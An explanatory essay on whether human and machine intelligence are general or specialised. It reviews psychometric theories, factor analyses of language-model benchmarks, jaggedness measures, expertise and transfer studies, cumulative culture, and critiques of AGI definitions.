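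Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory builds on Thomson's by specifying the units. Some are processes for one kind of material, such as words or shapes, while others are forms of attention that many tasks need, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. No single process is necessary for every test question. In their formula, the chance of getting a question right is the product of the chances of success in each domain. Someone whose spatial processes are good enough nine times in ten, but whose attention holds up only half the time, will solve 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of spatial puzzles. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50%, because attention is the bottleneck. The theory would explain why working memory is so closely related to performance on reasoning tests. Unlike Thomson's version, it would also explain why verbal tests correlate more with one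 another than with spatial tests. Conway and colleagues admit that the theory does not yet specify exactly which attention processes are involved.

Genetic data count against the simplest single-cause account. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* modelled the genetic correlations among twelve tests in UK Biobank. A single factor fitted poorly, at 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while three correlated factors fitted much better, at 0.96. Studies of brain damage suggest that cognitive abilities have both a general and a specific component. *Cognition Disconnected* mapped the injuries of 473 patients against their losses in language, memory, processing speed and spatial ability. The maps overlapped less after the researchers removed the part of each score that correlated with g, and in many cases a distinct area for a particular ability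 appeared only then.

Testing mutualism's prediction about growth requires data from people tested more than once. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 24 on vocabulary and pattern puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. If g drives both scores, neither ability should directly affect growth in the other. Cattell's theory, in which people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge, predicts that good reasoners will gain more vocabulary, but not the reverse. Mutualism predicts effects in both directions, and the study found both.

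Other researchers have since questioned the method behind this seemingly strong evidence. If two pupils get the same score on the first reasoning test but one has a much better vocabulary, she is more likely to have scored below her usual level, because the two abilities go together. She will probably improve more the next time even if vocabulary does nothing for reasoning. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, reanalysed a similar study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren. Because they could not get the original data, they simulated data with the same correlations. Of five statistical models, only the kind used in the original study suggested that one ability boosted the other. A model in which neither ability affected the other fitted the data very well. Sorjonen had earlier raised the same doubt about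 Kievit and colleagues' result. Mutualism may still be right, but its most direct evidence is now in question.

The claim that people are specialised depends little on which account is correct. Sampling, mutualism and process overlap all describe a mind made of many parts, but a mind made of specialised parts need not be specialised as a whole. Twenty processes can combine in more than a million ways, and if even a small fraction of the combinations are useful, a person can do a great many different things with them. A single underlying capacity would not by itself show that people are general, because it could be something as unintelligent as a good energy supply.

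### A general factor in language models

Language models are also tested on batteries of tasks, so researchers can look for a general factor in their scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). More than half of the possible scores are missing, partly because the oldest models were never tested on the newest benchmarks. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlapping scores, every pair is positively correlated, and the average correlation is 0.82.

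Krakauer uses principal component analysis, a close relative of Spearman's method. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. It captures 90% of the variation among the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. The typical figure for people is 40–60%. If this share measured breadth, language models would have been much more general than people by 2024.

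The paper's title comes from the result Krakauer gets when he divides the models by date, using four of the benchmarks and leaving out the science questions.

| Release period | Models | Share on first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that in 2023 every laboratory was improving its models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, so the models differed mainly in scale. They began to differ in kind later, when some laboratories built models that reason at length before answering and others trained theirs specially for code or for using tools.

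This is plausible, but the last row of the table can't support it. Krakauer checked his other results with permutation tests, which shuffle the scores at random to remove any real connection between benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component's share reached at least 64% in one shuffle in twenty. With only four models, chance would produce such a figure more often, and he says four are too few for the test. The better evidence is that the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% on the five-benchmark set between the second and third periods, but each period has only seven models. None of his permutation tests confirmed a second factor.

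He also subtracts the first component and examines what is left. Most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24, and he concludes that models trade one ability off against another. But the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. The five benchmarks contribute about equally to the first component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, and one can be high only if others are low. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be close to −0.25 whatever the data. The correlations that stay positive, between competition maths and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

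A deeper problem is that AI models differ greatly from people taking a test, such as the children Spearman studied. Each new model is meant to beat the last, most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and laboratories work to raise their scores on the benchmarks in the analysis. Analysing early and late models together is like giving toddlers and adults the same tests. The adults would do better at everything, producing a large general factor that mostly reflected age. Krakauer accepts all this and corrects for release date, which lowers the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

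Model size may also help explain the general factor in machines. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied a large public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor looked like a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. Larger models do better on all kinds of tests, and there is nothing comparable among people. Researchers therefore understand the general factor in machines better than the one in humans. Much of it seems to reflect the resources used to build a model rather than a faculty of reason.

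The factor still appears in larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a July 2026 leaderboard of 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Among the 96 configurations with a full set of scores, the first component captured 79.4% of the variation. Some of these configurations are the same model at different settings, which may make the scores look more alike than they should.

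Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the others, a test that does not depend on how much variation a factor captures. Three factors predicted slightly better than one with simple linear methods, but one predicted better than three with methods based on decision trees. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise finds that a single number for each model predicts most benchmark scores well. It also describes an analysis by Burnham in which the second component was "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and maths that was common in Anthropic's Claude models. One number therefore summarises well how language models differ on the usual tests, though it loses a little information.

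### Strange intelligence

None of this helps to compare a language model with a person. Before looking for a general factor, researchers subtract each benchmark's average score across models to put the benchmarks on a common scale. This removes any pattern that all the models share, such as being good at maths and bad at reading a clock face.

This pattern interests the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they call a mind familiar to the degree that it thinks like us, and strange to the degree that it does not. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and an AI system is stranger than either because it shares no evolutionary history or bodily needs with any animal. A strange intelligence may be superhuman at one task and worse than a child at another. It may also make an absurd mistake in the middle of a task it otherwise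 does very well.

They argue against the idea that AI climbs a single line from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and count it as more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. To turn this into one number, someone would have to list the possible tasks and decide how much each matters. They say one formula might give a system a score of 3.56, but another equally reasonable formula would give a very different score.

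A single failure therefore proves little. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody notices, and an image classifier will then mislabel it with high confidence. Critics have concluded that such systems understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which would look just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them. They apply the same rule to successes such as a high IQ score, which is informative about a person only because it correlates with other abilities among people.

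Their argument is weaker when they suggest that general intelligence may not be real even in people. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed several separate intelligences, and they speak of "poor correlations" among human intellectual skills. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* notes that Gardner's theory has little evidence, while g as a statistical factor is now largely undisputed. Spearman's table alone shows correlations of 0.5 and more between subjects as different as maths and music.

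Their main argument doesn't depend on Gardner, though. The weights in a human g score come from how scores vary together in the human population, so they are not arbitrary. Language models' scores correlate differently, which gives different weights. To put people and models on one scale, we would need a population containing both, and somebody would have to decide how many of each to include and which tests to give them.

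A system that was better than people at every task would score higher however the tasks were weighted. The argument against measuring intelligence on a single line therefore does not rule out superintelligence in this strong sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that such a system is unlikely, and that people will keep doing some things better as long as their minds are built differently from machines. This prediction about technology needs separate support.

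### Measuring jaggedness

A Google DeepMind team has tried to measure how strange a model's profile is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by comparing a model with people on each task:

*z* = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. A *z* of 1 means that the model scores one standard deviation above the average person, ahead of about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. Some machine scores are so far above the human range that they would outweigh all the others, so the team caps *z* at 3 and −3. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of a model's capped *z*-scores across all the tasks. *J* is zero for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

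Two Gemini models and two tests illustrate the method. AIME is a 15-question contest for strong school math students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | *z* | Gemini 3 Pro | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z*-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91. The newer model is less jagged, mainly because its *z*-score on the puzzles is higher. Morris and colleagues offer this as a worked example and do not claim to have measured how jagged either model is overall.

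The example also shows that the choice of weights can reverse the conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an average *z* of 0.49, so it seems somewhat better than people. If visual puzzles counted three times as much as maths, its average would be −0.27, and it would seem somewhat worse.

The choice of people matters just as much. Those who sit AIME are already very good at maths, as the team acknowledges by calling this an expert baseline. Against ordinary adults, most of whom could hardly answer a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably hit the upper limit of 3, raising its *J* from 1.50 to 2.01. Also, a perfect 15 on AIME gives a *z* of only 2.50, so the newer model had little room to pull further ahead in maths while it was catching up on the puzzles. Some of the apparent smoothing could come from the exam being too easy.

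The remaining choice is which tasks to test. Morris and colleagues suggest three kinds: broad mental abilities like those psychologists test, which a rival AGI score also uses; practical skills such as writing and coding; and the jobs people give AI systems. They see advantages in each. A model that performs evenly across one list could perform unevenly across another.

The index can't show whether human intelligence is general, because the average person has a *z* of zero on every task, and therefore a *J* of zero, by definition. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this, calling jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric" and noting that no single person is equally good at everything. How jagged an individual is depends on g. If people's scores on different tests correlate at *r*, the average squared spread within one person's profile is 1 − *r* when there are many tests. With a correlation of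 0.5, a typical person's *J* is about 0.7. If all tests correlated perfectly, everyone's *J* would be zero, but this wouldn't make anyone better at any task.

Despite the unevenness, the team wants to keep the idea of AGI as the floor beneath a model's abilities. Abilities above the floor may transform an industry or cause harm long before the floor reaches human level. The floor is worth tracking, but its height depends on the weakest task in the list and is measured against human performance. When no human can do a task, the average and the standard deviation are both zero and the formula breaks down. Morris and colleagues recommend the cut-off partly for this reason. With the cut-off, a machine that recovered a password from the sound of typing would get a 3, the same as one that matched the top 0.1% of people in an ordinary exam.

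## How much of human ability is learned knowledge?

A test score measures what a person can do at the time, but not how they acquired that ability. The knowledge premise is that people have to learn a great deal of what they can do, and that a great deal of this learning comes from other people. Psychologists have tested the first claim mainly on experts, whose abilities can look general until the task changes.

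### Experts away from their own subject

Chess masters can look at a position for five seconds and then set it up again from memory with hardly a mistake. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot reported this after finding little difference in how masters and weaker players think. The masters considered better moves than the weaker players did, but not more of them.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. The positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces. After one look, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. The master did no better than the other two on boards with randomly placed pieces, and all three did worse on those boards than the beginner had on real positions.

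So the master seems to have had an ordinary memory but to have known much more about chess. Chase and Simon suggested that anyone can hold only about five items in mind at once, but that a master's items are larger. A master sees a castled king with its rook and pawns as one familiar pattern, while a beginner sees five separate pieces. Five such patterns can fill most of a board, and the usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 of them.

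The original study tested only three chess players, and its finding that stronger players had no advantage in remembering random boards was not quite right. Gobet and Waters tested 36 players and found that the stronger ones did remember random boards better. This may be because they knew more patterns, and so recognized more of the few that appear on a random board by chance, rather than because they had better memories in general.

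Other kinds of expertise seem to be narrow too. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects many examples. Neurologists do poorly when they diagnose heart cases. When surgeons tried a virtual-reality simulator for keyhole surgery, only earlier practice on the same simulator predicted their scores, while years in practice and the number of keyhole operations they had done did not. The surgical result is hard to interpret, though, because a simulator that felt nothing like an operation would produce the same result even if the surgeons' skill was broad.

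Radiologists are a better test, because they spend their working lives looking for small abnormalities in images and so might well be good at finding anything hidden in a picture. In *Perceptual skill, radiology expertise, and visual test performance with NINA and WALDO*, Nodine and Krupinski asked radiologists and laypeople to search complicated scenes for hidden targets such as the cartoon character Waldo. According to *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, the radiologists were no better than laypeople at finding Waldo. The same paper adds that novices can learn to locate abnormalities in medical images without years of medical training. A review, *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, finds wide support for the view that this expertise is specific to its field, as it is in chess.

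There are exceptions. Radiologists seem better than other people at detecting faint contrast, and *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who interpret medical images for a living are less easily fooled by illusions. But such comparisons can't easily show whether the work improves people's perception or attracts people who already had these abilities.

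How narrow an expert's ability looks in a study also depends on who else is in it. Neurologists look bad at heart disease next to cardiologists, but they would look good next to people with no medical training. Much of what neurologists know about the body and about examining patients also applies to heart problems.

### Carrying an idea from one problem to another

Experts' abilities may be narrow because so much of their skill is habit, and habits are tied to particular situations. Ideas should be easier to apply to new situations. The best-known test of this uses a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. People are asked how the doctor can destroy the tumour without harming the healthy tissue.

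The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave some students a story with the same idea. A general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads to it will explode if a large force passes. He divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. The table shows how many students then thought of using several rays, including some whose answers were incomplete.

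| What the students had read | Hint that a story might help? | Number of students | Found the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 50 | 8% |
| The fortress story, still in front of them | Yes | 47 | 76% |
| Three stories, learned by heart | Yes | 12 | 92% |
| Three stories, learned by heart | No | 15 | 20% |
| The fortress story alone, learned by heart | No | 17 | 41% |

The two groups who learned three stories remembered the fortress story equally well, and the hint given to one group didn't say which story to use or how. Yet 11 of the 12 students with the hint found the answer, compared with only three of the 15 without it. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they had never thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one student in the group without the hint made the connection alone.

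These groups are small, but later work has found similar results. Pedone (2001) reports that typically about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% solve it with one, and roughly another 50% solve it after a hint.

Kilov takes this as evidence that people are bad at analogy and that they need knowledge of a subject to recognise which kind of problem they are facing. He also cites a study in which students learned to solve a puzzle about planting a garden, then tried a puzzle about a marching band that used the same mathematics. Only 50–68% succeeded even when the experimenters told them exactly which numbers corresponded, so the others' difficulty could not have been noticing the connection.

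The radiation problem can also be read more favourably. After one vague sentence of encouragement, nearly every student applied an idea from a story about attacking a fortress to cancer treatment, a subject most of them knew nothing about. Until then, they had lacked a reason to think about fortresses. People know many stories, and almost none will help with any given problem, so it may be sensible not to search through them all.

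### Does training one skill improve the rest?

If practicing a demanding skill improved mental ability in general, learned skill would be less narrow than it appears. Parents and schools have hoped that chess and music would have this effect, and companies have built a multibillion-dollar industry on brain-training games.

Near transfer is when a skill carries over to something closely related, as when algebra helps with geometry. Far transfer is when it carries over to something only loosely related, as it would if algebra helped with Chinese. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, summarise an analysis that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants in all. The training programmes included chess, music, video games, exercise games and working-memory exercises. They produced near transfer, but far transfer averaged 0.12 of a standard deviation, equivalent to a little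 under two IQ points.

Even this small gain may come from how the studies were run and which ones were published. In many of them the comparison group did nothing, so only the trained group had a reason to expect an improvement. Studies with positive results are also more likely to be published. When the analysis included only comparison groups that did some other activity, and corrected for unpublished studies, average far transfer fell to 0.00. The averages for individual programmes and age groups ranged from −0.03 to 0.02, about what chance would produce if none of the programmes worked. The chess figure is the least certain because it is based on only three samples.

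Not everyone accepts such an absolute conclusion. *Training Willpower* lists 16 meta-analyses of training, four of which found significant far transfer, but it uses "far" more loosely. If memory training improved performance on a laboratory test of resisting distraction, that would count, even though both tasks use the same broad kind of mental control.

These results are consistent with people having a general ability that affects everything they learn, even if a few months of training cannot increase it. Sala and Gobet (2017) note in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess masters and expert musicians seem to be more intelligent than average, although teaching children chess or music does little for their other abilities in the better studies. The obvious explanation is that ability helps people become masters, just as height helps children at basketball even though practice doesn't make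 them taller.

### More with less, or more with more

Researchers have recently disagreed about how much all this narrow skill counts as intelligence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), the complexity scientist David Krakauer, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argue that knowing a lot of separate things is only capability. They reserve the word "intelligence" for doing "more with less", which means solving many problems quickly with a few compact ideas.

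Their main example is the inverse square law. A lamp's light is a quarter as strong at twice the distance and a ninth as strong at three times the distance. The same rule describes gravity, the force between electric charges and the fading of sound, so someone who understands it can use it in four branches of physics. A calculator, by contrast, contains many efficient methods for doing sums but cannot adapt any of them to a new purpose. They observe that gifted mathematicians are often rather poor at calculation.

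In one experiment, monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols and had to work out which set was in force. After many hours of trial and error, both species developed the same pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. People could also develop this pattern within minutes if someone explained the task in a sentence.

Kilov thinks this standard is so demanding that most human thinking fails to meet it. He says people solve problems by "rummaging through a well-stocked toolbox", and that experts usually seem flexible because they have a very large number of separate routines. They have met so many cases that what seems new to an onlooker is familiar to them. In his terms, they do "more with more". He concludes that if people count as general intelligences, so should a machine made of millions of specialised modules with no unifying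 ideas.

Kilov has good evidence that stored routines can hurt performance. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices when experimenters changed the rules, and expert accountants had more trouble with a new tax law. Strong chess players who had solved four puzzles with the same trick used it again on a fifth and missed a better solution, which some weaker players found. But these studies are also a problem for Kilov, because the novices adapted quite well with far fewer routines to draw on and must have been using something else.

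Kilov also cites two matches that Garry Kasparov played in 1998. Kasparov beat an opponent 4–0, but a month later, when both men could consult a computer, he only drew 3–3. Kilov infers that Kasparov's superiority had come mostly from recognising patterns and calculating quickly. But the computers took over the calculating, so the draw is weak evidence about Kasparov's store of patterns, and six games is a small sample.

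Kilov extends the argument to scientific discovery, which he thinks owes more to volume and luck than to a gift for unifying ideas. Scientists try many ideas without knowing which will succeed, and the few who succeed repeatedly may just be fortunate. If ten thousand people each toss a coin twenty times, he points out, some will get at least fifteen heads without any special technique. (He expects about ten of them. The correct number is about 207, which helps his case.)

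He supports this with a 2016 study of scientists' careers by Roberta Sinatra and others, which found that a scientist's most influential paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. But the study also found that scientists differed in how much influence they tended to get out of an idea, and that this difference was fairly stable through a career, which wouldn't happen if success were only luck.

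### Who learns fastest

People who practice for the same number of hours don't end up equally skilled, which suggests that expertise is more than a collection of learned patterns. In *Intelligence and educational achievement* (2007), Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children from reasoning tests at age 11 to national examinations at 16. The general factor in the tests correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in the exam results. Pothos and Widdows report in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) that intelligence tests also predict job performance.

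The correlation doesn't prove that a general capacity caused the later learning. Eleven-year-olds have already been at school for years, and those with a good vocabulary and helpful parents have an advantage in both the tests and the exams. One of the surgical studies that Kilov cites as evidence of narrowness examined the learning itself more closely. In 2002, Kyle Wanzel and colleagues taught trainee surgeons a spatially complicated procedure. Trainees who had scored well on tests of spatial ability did it better at first, but the others caught up after more practice and feedback. Spatial ability seems to have had more effect on how fast the trainees learned than on how good they could become.

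Schooling makes it harder to separate ability from learned knowledge, because it raises scores on the tests that are supposed to measure ability. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points. Schooling probably causes the gain, because some of the studies used changes in the school-leaving age, which kept some children in school regardless of ability. The gain is also much larger than any achieved through brain training.

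An earlier study by Ritchie and others followed about a thousand Scots tested at 11 and again at around 70. The data fitted best if education had improved particular skills rather than the general factor itself. This suggests that the effect of schooling may not be the far transfer that the training studies failed to find. Children spend thousands of hours at school on words, numbers and following written instructions, and intelligence tests rely heavily on all three. This evidence tends to support Kilov on this point.

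His argument does less well at explaining how people solve problems they have never practised. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 45 students read about the fortress without its ending and had to say what the general should do. Twenty-two of them worked out that he should split up his army and use different roads. Few can have had any experience of storming fortresses. They surely used what they knew about roads and armies, but no stored routine contained the answer. Nine of the 22 went on to solve the tumour problem, compared with three of the other 23.

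Kilov concedes that people sometimes do more with less, and that the inverse square law is one example. But Krakauer and colleagues understate how much their examples depend on stored knowledge. A person can learn a task from one sentence only after years of learning a language, and almost everyone who uses the inverse square law learned it from a teacher. A compact idea saves a great deal of effort for people who know it, but very few people ever discover one.

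### Knowledge that no one person could invent

Krakauer and colleagues themselves describe cultural evolution as handing down increasingly effective symbols and procedures. Anthropologists call the result cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that grow over generations beyond what one person could invent. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tries to show how much people depend on it by examining what happens when they have to live without it.

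In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills and their companion John King ran short of food at Cooper's Creek, in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people lived comfortably there and had given the explorers cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern. The explorers learned to find and grind nardoo themselves and ate several pounds of it a day, but they grew steadily weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers did not know how the Yandruwandha prepared it to make it safe. Burke and Wills died, but King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

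Illness and exhaustion made it harder for the explorers to experiment, and they had only weeks, but the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland went about forty years without reinventing tools they had lost. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their oldest and most knowledgeable members, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows and arrows, or the spears they used for fishing. Without these they could not hunt caribou or catch much fish, and their numbers fell. They had strong reasons to reinvent the tools, and some of them had seen the tools in use. But the group learned to make them again only in the 1860s, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them.

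A lack of intelligence does not easily explain this, since the people who taught the Polar Inuit were no more intelligent than they were. A kayak depends on many details that its maker copied and never had to discover.

Henrich has argued that large, well-connected groups keep and improve their technology because they contain more people to learn from, and that small, isolated groups tend to lose it. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013). In a computer game, players in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own over many rounds, learning from each other. Larger groups were better at preserving what they had been shown, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both tools in use.

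A larger group does not always help. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found in 2010 that larger groups had no advantage when people learned from one another how to make paper aeroplanes, perhaps because people need only one good example to copy. Archaeologists disagree about whether population size explains the technologies that past societies gained and lost. Having many people think about a problem at once also differs from having many generations work on it. MIRI's reply to Chollet describes a single chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who chose their moves together online with advice from four chess masters.

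### Civilisation without the brain

Chollet made the strongest claim for culture in his 2017 essay, writing that human intelligence is contained "not in our brain but in our civilization". He argued that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. He described a smart human raised in the jungle as "but a hairless ape", and said that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence, even after they return to society.

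There are few cases of children who grew up without human company, and some may have been disabled or badly neglected before anyone found them. Yudkowsky, in MIRI's reply, accepts the cases but not what Chollet infers from them. The visual cortex does not develop properly in an animal raised in darkness, but this doesn't mean that light contains the instructions for seeing. Animals have always grown up with light, so evolution could produce brains that rely on it. Human children have always grown up among people, so their brains may need company and conversation to develop, even if most of the machinery for thinking is built in.

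The more direct reply is to compare children with other animals given the same upbringing. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a baby chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their son Donald, treating the two as much alike as they could. Gua was ahead of Donald at several everyday tasks, but she never learned to speak. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers, did much better. He learned to use hundreds of symbols and could follow spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old child, though the child went on to learn a great deal more.

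Magnus Vinding agrees with Chollet about most of this. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, he argues that the huge gap between what people and chimpanzees achieve arose mostly between early and modern humans, as a result of culture. "The human brain does not accomplish much in isolation", he writes. But he also says that any educated person can learn a good deal about the history of life and the future of the universe, "whereas no chimp can". He attributes this to people's unusual capacity to learn language, learn from others and cooperate.

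Esther Herrmann and colleagues tried to measure this difference in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, too young to have had any schooling. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying someone's solution to a problem or following a pointing finger.

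| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at dealing with the physical world, but they were about twice as good at learning from and understanding others. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people have a special set of social skills, rather than simply more general intelligence than apes, and that these skills appear early and let people learn what others in their culture know.

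The comparison was not entirely fair to the apes, who had to learn from and communicate with another species while the children dealt with their own. The children were also tested at only one age. A ten-year-old would easily beat any chimpanzee on the physical tests, but we cannot tell from the results how much of that later lead comes from learning and how much from brain growth.

If Herrmann and colleagues are right, their finding partly supports both sides of the argument about specialisation. Learning from other people is a specialised skill in that evolution produced it for a particular purpose, but it works on almost any subject. The skill that lets a child copy a knot also lets them copy long multiplication, and can later help them learn keyhole surgery.

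### Why there is no single percentage

A journalist is said to have asked Donald Hebb whether nature or nurture contributes more to personality, and Hebb asked in return whether the length or the width of a rectangle contributes more to its area. Knowledge and the capacity to learn seem to combine in much the same way. Burke and Wills had the capacity to learn but lacked the knowledge. Gua had a good upbringing but not a brain that could make full use of it.

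We can still ask whether a difference in ability comes mostly from knowledge or from capacity. Yudkowsky remarks that somebody in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. Human brains have hardly changed since then, so nearly all of the difference between that person and us is knowledge, as Chollet says. The difference between the child Donald and the chimpanzee Gua was mostly capacity, since they had the same home. Between two surgeons, practice at the particular operation probably matters most, although capacity affects how much practice each needs.

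The knowledge premise therefore holds up well, but it supports the specialisation premise less than it may seem to. Each person's knowledge is narrow, and experts often know little about fields close to their own. Yet the surgeon could have become a neurologist, or learned bridge or Mandarin, with much the same brain. Whether human intelligence is specialised depends on everything people could learn, and any one expert has learned only a small part of that. Studying everything that human cultures know would not reveal the limits of human learning either, because cultures can pass on only the skills that someone was able to learn.

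## Can humans define artificial general intelligence if they are not general?

People can learn a great deal but not everything, which Goldfeder and colleagues think undermines the usual definitions of AGI. They sort these definitions by whether a system must be able to *do* tasks immediately or only be able to *learn* them. For example, a doctor who speaks no Portuguese couldn't work effectively in a Lisbon clinic today but might be very good there in two years. They also sort the definitions by which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or all important tasks humans can do.

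Goldfeder and colleagues then apply three tests. A definition must be feasible, meaning that something could meet it in theory. It must be consistent, so that if it claims to be general, it describes something that is general. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

Every AGI definition in their list fails, including four that have shaped the debate. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes measuring how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems by how well and how widely they perform. OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

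| Definition | Do or learn? | Which tasks? | Main fault, according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Do | Anything computable | Not feasible |
| Chollet | Learn | Anything humans can do | Not consistent |
| Morris and colleagues | Do | A wide range of what humans can do | Not feasible |
| OpenAI's Charter | Do | Most economically valuable work | Not assessable |

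### A score across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program, in an environment whose rules it does not know. The agent acts, sees what happens and receives rewards, which can never add up to more than 1. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over all computable environments.

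Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight in the score. A game-playing program that earns the full reward in one 30-bit environment and nothing anywhere else scores 2^−30, or about a billionth. A learner that earns only a tenth of the reward in a single 10-bit environment scores about 100,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very simple agent that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

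They favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. Anyone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to simplicity as a basis for the definition.

Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because nothing with finite resources could be highly able at so many tasks. That would be a good objection if the definition required excellence at every task, but it sets no pass mark, and even an agent that acts at random has a score. A measure can be useful even if nothing can reach its maximum, just as speed is worth measuring although nothing with mass can reach the speed of light. The weights also shrink so fast that a finite number of environments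 accounts for almost all of the possible score, so an agent would gain little by spreading its effort evenly over infinitely many tasks. Legg and Hutter point out that the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to their measure, because it does not weight all environments equally.

Goldfeder and colleagues also say that the definition stresses ability over adaptability. This criticism seems wrong, because an agent in an unknown environment has to learn, and it loses reward if it learns slowly.

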